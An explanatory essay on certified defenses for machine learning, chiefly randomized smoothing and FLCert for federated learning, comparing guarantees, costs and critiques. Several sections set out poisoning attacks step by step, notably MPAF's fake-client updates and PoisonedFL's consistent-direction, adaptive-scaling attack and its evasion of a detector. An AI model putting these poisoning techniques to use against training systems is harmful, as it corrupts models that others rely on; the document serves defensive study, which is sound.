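FLCert handles five times as many malicious clients as the 2021 result, mostly because its groups average two clients instead of ten. With 100 malicious clients, about 65% of random groups of ten would contain at least one, so no lead would be large enough for a guarantee. With groups of two, the random variant needs a lead of about 38 points and the separate groups need 40. But the cautious estimate reduces the random variant's lead. In tests on MNIST, the random variant certified fewer inputs than the separate groups when there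 were few malicious clients, and more when there were many.

The guarantee also covers backdoor attacks, as long as the server computes the certificate for the input with the trigger pattern on it. A small pattern rarely changes the vote of a model trained by honest clients, and Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy with and without the pattern.

### What "tight" means

Cohen's radius, the top-k radius, the bagging bound and the bound for random client groups each come with a second theorem showing that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from the vote shares (or estimates of them) alone. For any attack beyond the limit, the proofs construct a classifier or training algorithm that fits those vote shares but for which the winner loses or ties. For smoothing, this is the classifier with the flat boundary, and for client groups it is an algorithm that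 switches from y to z whenever a malicious client is present.

The FLCert paper has no such theorem for separate groups, but the same construction works there. Suppose m* + 1 malicious clients are in different groups that voted for y, and each switches its group's vote to z. Plain averaging comes close to this worst case, because a single malicious client can control the average.

An attack just beyond a tight bound may still fail against a real system. FLCert may withstand more than m* malicious clients if the groups use an aggregation rule that resists them, but the proof does not account for the rule. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not use knowledge of the training algorithm. In the 2022 tests with 200 groups, certified accuracy was about the same whether the groups used plain averaging, the trimmed mean or the median. Krum lowered certified accuracy because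 it bases each update on a single client. FLTrust raised it when there were few malicious clients, apparently because the server's clean examples made the group models more accurate.

A larger guarantee therefore requires either an assumption about the algorithm or a bigger lead in the vote. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020), which Cao co-wrote, assumes that the algorithm is nearest neighbors, which gives an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Because the algorithm already takes a vote, there is no need to train many models. The proof relies on this structure, so it does not apply to neural networks.

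In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) take the second route by mixing clients with different kinds of data in each group, which makes the leads bigger. On very uneven data, their certificates tolerate about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert's. But they sort clients by the updates they send, and they acknowledge that an attacker could falsify an update to influence which group a client joins. This seems to deserve more concern than they give it. FLCert's proof requires the groups to stay the same under attack, which is why FLCert hashes fixed client IDs. If one false update can rearrange several groups, a malicious client can affect more than one vote, and the formula for m* no longer applies.

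## What the guarantees cost and what they leave out

Few critics of certified defenses dispute the proofs. Their complaints are about how little the proofs cover and how much they cost.

### Small radii

Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet is for changes up to size 0.5. A photograph usually enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of size 0.5 moves each number by 0.0013, about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Nobody would notice if every number moved by one full step, but that change has size 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Position* that many certificates are too small to rule out changes people cannot see.

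A different kind of noise would not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied guarantees that limit the change to any single input value rather than the overall size of the change. They proved that when noise affects each of an input's d values independently, the largest possible guarantee of this kind shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

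A classifier that depends only on an image's average brightness shows why. Independent noise mostly cancels out in an average, so noise with standard deviation σ in each value shifts the average by only about σ/√d, while an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts it by the full ε. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 values, σ/√d is again a third of a step, so a very slight brightening shifts the average as much as the noise does. A guarantee that holds for every classifier has to hold for this one too. Stronger noise raises the limit, but even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, a guarantee of four steps per value would need a σ of about 1.6, which is enough to drown out values between 0 and 1.

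Noise sampled from a cube, which Cao and Gong used in region-based classification, does worse. With their setting of r = 0.3 on MNIST, Kumar and colleagues' formula implies that vote shares alone could not have certified an overall change larger than about 0.02.

Kumar and colleagues note that the limit does not apply to the overall size of a change. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the ordinary radius that contains 1/√d, and concludes that this radius also shrinks as d grows. For Gaussian noise, however, the other factor in the bound grows like √d, so the two cancel and the cap stays at about 5σ for images of any size.

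The best reply to the complaint is that radii grow as networks get better at labeling noisy images. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the state of the art is to clean each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before classifying it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST at radius 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method it tested.

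The highest recent figures for CIFAR-10 use a different measure, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% at a sum of 0.5 and 81.0% at a sum of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. A sum of 0.5 limits the attacker more strictly than an overall size of 0.5, so these figures can't be compared with Cohen's. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. A guarantee for the approximation may not hold for the network itself, so it seems too early to treat these figures as equivalent to ordinary certificates.

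### Samples, models and accuracy

Smoothing needs many noisy copies because the server has to estimate the winner's share of the vote from a sample. If all n copies get the same label, and the certificate may be wrong with probability 0.001, the most that one can conclude is that the true share is at least 0.001^(1/n). For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Share is at least | Certified radius |
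|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 2.2 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 100,000 takes a thousand times the work but multiplies the radius by only about 2.5, and another tenfold increase adds very little. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because it takes so much computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 images.

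The computation required is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the copies do not depend on each other. Cullen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, point out that a user can split the copies over any number of processors, each of which needs only enough memory for the model. Alternative methods that trace every possible change through a network's layers need no sampling, but they take too much time and memory to scale to large networks. Mangal and colleagues cite a case in which such methods needed up to five minutes per input on a small network.

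Cao and colleagues found that FLCert is less accurate than plain averaging with a single model when nobody attacks, and that the gap widens as the number of groups grows, since each model then learns from fewer clients. But more groups also let FLCert tolerate more malicious clients, so whoever runs the system has to trade accuracy against robustness.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) tested FLCert with 1,200 honest clients in ten groups of 120, using the median within each group. Without an attack, its error was 3.3% on MNIST, compared with 2.1% for a single model trained by plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 it was 37.9% against 34.2%, and on Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, 18.3% against 8.7%. Much of the gap on Purchase comes from the median, since a single model trained with the median had an error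 of 16.7%. On MNIST, the vote among groups did better than the single median model, whose error was 4.7%. The loss of accuracy is probably larger with the 500 groups of two clients that Cao and colleagues used on MNIST.

Those 500 groups also produce 500 models, and the system has to store them all and query each one for every prediction. Cao and colleagues consider this manageable because the models can be compressed and run in parallel. That is plausible for a data center, but much less so for a keyboard app that makes its predictions on the phone.

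Clients, however, need not do more work. In one MNIST comparison, a single model took about 1,000 rounds to converge. A tenth of the clients took part in each round, so an average client trained 100 times. Models for groups of two clients converged in fewer than 100 rounds. When Cao and colleagues gave each FLCert client the same 100 rounds, certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 73%, and unlimited training would have raised it only to 74%.

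The variant with random groups could not certify a single input against even one malicious client on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and the motion-sensor data with 30. This is the same sampling problem that limits smoothing. On CIFAR-10 the server trained 20 models, and its estimates had to hold for all 10,000 test images at once with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 20 models agree on a label, the cautious estimate of that label's share is only about 45%, and the method abstains when the estimate is below half.

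Cao and colleagues could certify some motion-sensor inputs against up to eight malicious clients by training 500 models on random pairs of clients, but each client had to help train about 33 models. Training a model for each possible pair would have taken only 435 models and removed the need to estimate from a random sample. The variant that divides clients into separate groups also needs no estimate. With 15 groups, it can certify inputs against up to seven malicious clients, and each client helps train only one model.

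### The ceiling on malicious clients

With separate groups, FLCert cannot certify a prediction against more malicious clients than half the number of groups, because its bound is half the winning label's lead in votes, and that lead cannot exceed the number of groups. With 500 groups, the limit is 250 malicious clients. That is a quarter of the clients in the MNIST tests, but only 0.025% of the clients in a system with a million. If 0.1% of those million clients, or 1,000, were malicious, FLCert would need at least 2,000 groups, each with its own model, and more if the models ever disagreed.

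Bagging has a similar limit. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show that no guarantee holds once the poisoned examples reach more than half of the models. They also show that the usual certified accuracy is too pessimistic below that point, because it assumes the attacker can choose different poisoned examples for each test input, when a real attacker has to make one choice for the whole test set. Computing the true worst case is hard, but they give a faster calculation that still improves on counting inputs one at a time. For certified federated learning, Nakada and colleagues (2026) reported an improvement of about a factor of two, which makes little difference for a system with a million clients.

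Cao's own work suggests that the ceiling is low. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) describe an attack that uses fake clients, which an attacker can create cheaply with free Android emulators. The attacker needs no data and no knowledge of the defense. Before training starts, the attacker picks a random, useless model w′. In each round, every fake client receives the current model w and sends back λ(w′ − w), where λ is a large number. These updates pull the shared model toward w′. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the simplest end of the range of poisoning attacks.

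In tests with 1,000 honest clients, ten fake ones were enough to reduce the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging to that of random guessing. On Purchase, the attack cut the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32% with 100 fake clients and by 49% with 250. It worked about as well when the server contacted only 1% of the clients in each round. Capping the length of each update helped only partly. On clothing images, the best accuracy under attack with a cap was 68%, compared with 85% with neither an attack nor a cap.

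Cao and Gong write that the group's own 2021 guarantee "does not consider fake clients". The later FLCert paper counts fakes as malicious clients, and its proof for separate groups covers them unchanged, since a fake client also lands in only one group. But there may be too many fakes for the guarantee to hold. If 1% of the clients in a million-client system were fake, there would be 10,000 of them, 40 times the maximum that 500 groups can tolerate.

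### PoisonedFL

Xie, Fang and Gong then built a stronger attack with fake clients, called PoisonedFL. They noticed that earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out. From one round to the next, MPAF reversed the direction of its push on more than 35% of the parameters, and the attack by Fang and colleagues did so on more than 40% late in training. PoisonedFL avoids this as follows:

1. Before training, the attacker decides at random, for each parameter, whether to push it up or down, and keeps to that choice in every round.
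2. The fake clients imitate the sizes of honest updates. To estimate these, the attacker takes the last change in the shared model and subtracts the fake clients' own contribution.
3. The attacker starts with updates eight times as long as the last change in the shared model. If the model has not moved in the chosen directions over the past 50 rounds more than chance would explain, the defense is probably filtering out the fakes, so the attacker shortens the updates by 30%.

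The attacker sees only the shared models that the server sends to every client. Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fakes. These are the error rates, in percent, on four of their five datasets:

| Dataset | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, attacked | FLCert, no attack | FLCert, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 88.7 | 3.3 | 88.1 |
| Clothing images | 16.7 | 88.4 | 17.5 | 71.9 |
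| Purchase | 21.5 | 67.3 | 18.3 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 88.8 | 37.9 | 90.0 |

Random guessing gives an error of 99% on Purchase and 90% on the others. The attack also broke the other six defenses that Xie and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients were enough to break all but two of the eight defenses. Xie and colleagues then designed detectors for PoisonedFL. One flagged clients whose updates never change direction, but the attack evaded it by reversing a random 8% or so of the directions in each round.

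FLTrust used to count against the claim that empirical defenses keep failing, but it now supports that claim. Cao and colleagues had tested it with up to 60% malicious clients, and here it failed with 17%. Their adaptive attack optimized each round separately, so their tests could not reveal an attack whose strength comes from consistency over thousands of rounds. On Purchase, FLTrust assigned fake updates slightly higher trust scores on average than honest ones.

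FLCert also failed, but this did not contradict its theorem. With ten groups, it could certify robustness against at most five malicious clients, and the attacker had 240, or about 24 in each group. All ten models were therefore open to attack, and a vote among ten poisoned models gives no protection. To disprove the theorem, an attack would have to change the label of an input with a certified security level of five while using five or fewer malicious clients, which is impossible if the proof is correct.

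FLTrust failed in conditions where it had seemed safe in tests, while FLCert failed far outside its stated limit, so a user who had read the limit would have been warned. The warning only helps if the user can keep the number of fake clients below the limit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is easier when the clients are a small number of verified banks or hospitals, which seems to be where FLCert's guarantee is most useful.

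### The dispute over CRFL

Cao and colleagues give CRFL, a certificate against backdoor attacks, a certified accuracy of zero once a single client is malicious, since that client can alter its data beyond the certificate's limit or use a different attack. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server trains a single model, limiting the size of its parameters and adding random noise to them in every round. At test time, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and decides by a vote of their predictions. The certificate also assumes that all malicious clients attack just once, in the same round.

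The CRFL paper in turn criticizes Cao's method for requiring hundreds of models and certifying only whole clients, whereas CRFL uses one model and can also certify against changes to individual examples or features.

In an outside test, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL could stop a newer backdoor attack once the noise was large enough for the certificate to cover the trigger, but only with a "huge sacrifice on accuracy".

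Cao and colleagues have the stronger argument if the attacker controls the client's software, because nothing then limits the data or the update. CRFL's certificate fits a weaker attacker, such as someone who can slightly alter what a sensor records. It limits how much each client changes, and an attacker who controls the software can freely exceed that limit. But the same objection applies to FLCert's limit on the number of malicious clients, which by Cao and Gong's own account is easy to exceed where emulators can pass as phones.

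### Whether a certificate means security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it a dog, the altered picture can be certified as "dog". In an extreme case, a classifier that labels everything "dog" with 75% of the vote would certify every input. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where to search, and that a certificate for small changes to pixel values generally does not cover a rotated image. They worry more that people who hear the word "guarantee" will skip other precautions.

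Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. They accept that real attackers are not confined to small changes in pixel values, and that few companies use certified defenses. But they regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical systems, and certification as the way to end the cycle of attacks and patches. They also prove that certified accuracy at ε is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attacker limited to changes of size ε, provided that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters the true label. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so the classifier that always answers "dog" scores badly.

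Mangal and colleagues also answer the case of the altered cat. If a picture is certified for changes up to ε and the attacker changed it by no more than ε, the model would have given the original the same label. The attack achieved nothing, although the model may have been wrong about the original too. Cullen and colleagues grant that the label stays the same if the attacker respects the limit, so the two groups disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a model's user can know the limit.

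The same reasoning applies to FLCert. A server can compute the certified security level from votes that malicious clients have already influenced. If the level is 100 and no more than 100 clients are malicious, the label is the same as it would have been without them. The votes do not show how many clients are malicious, so that number has to come from another source, such as identity checks.
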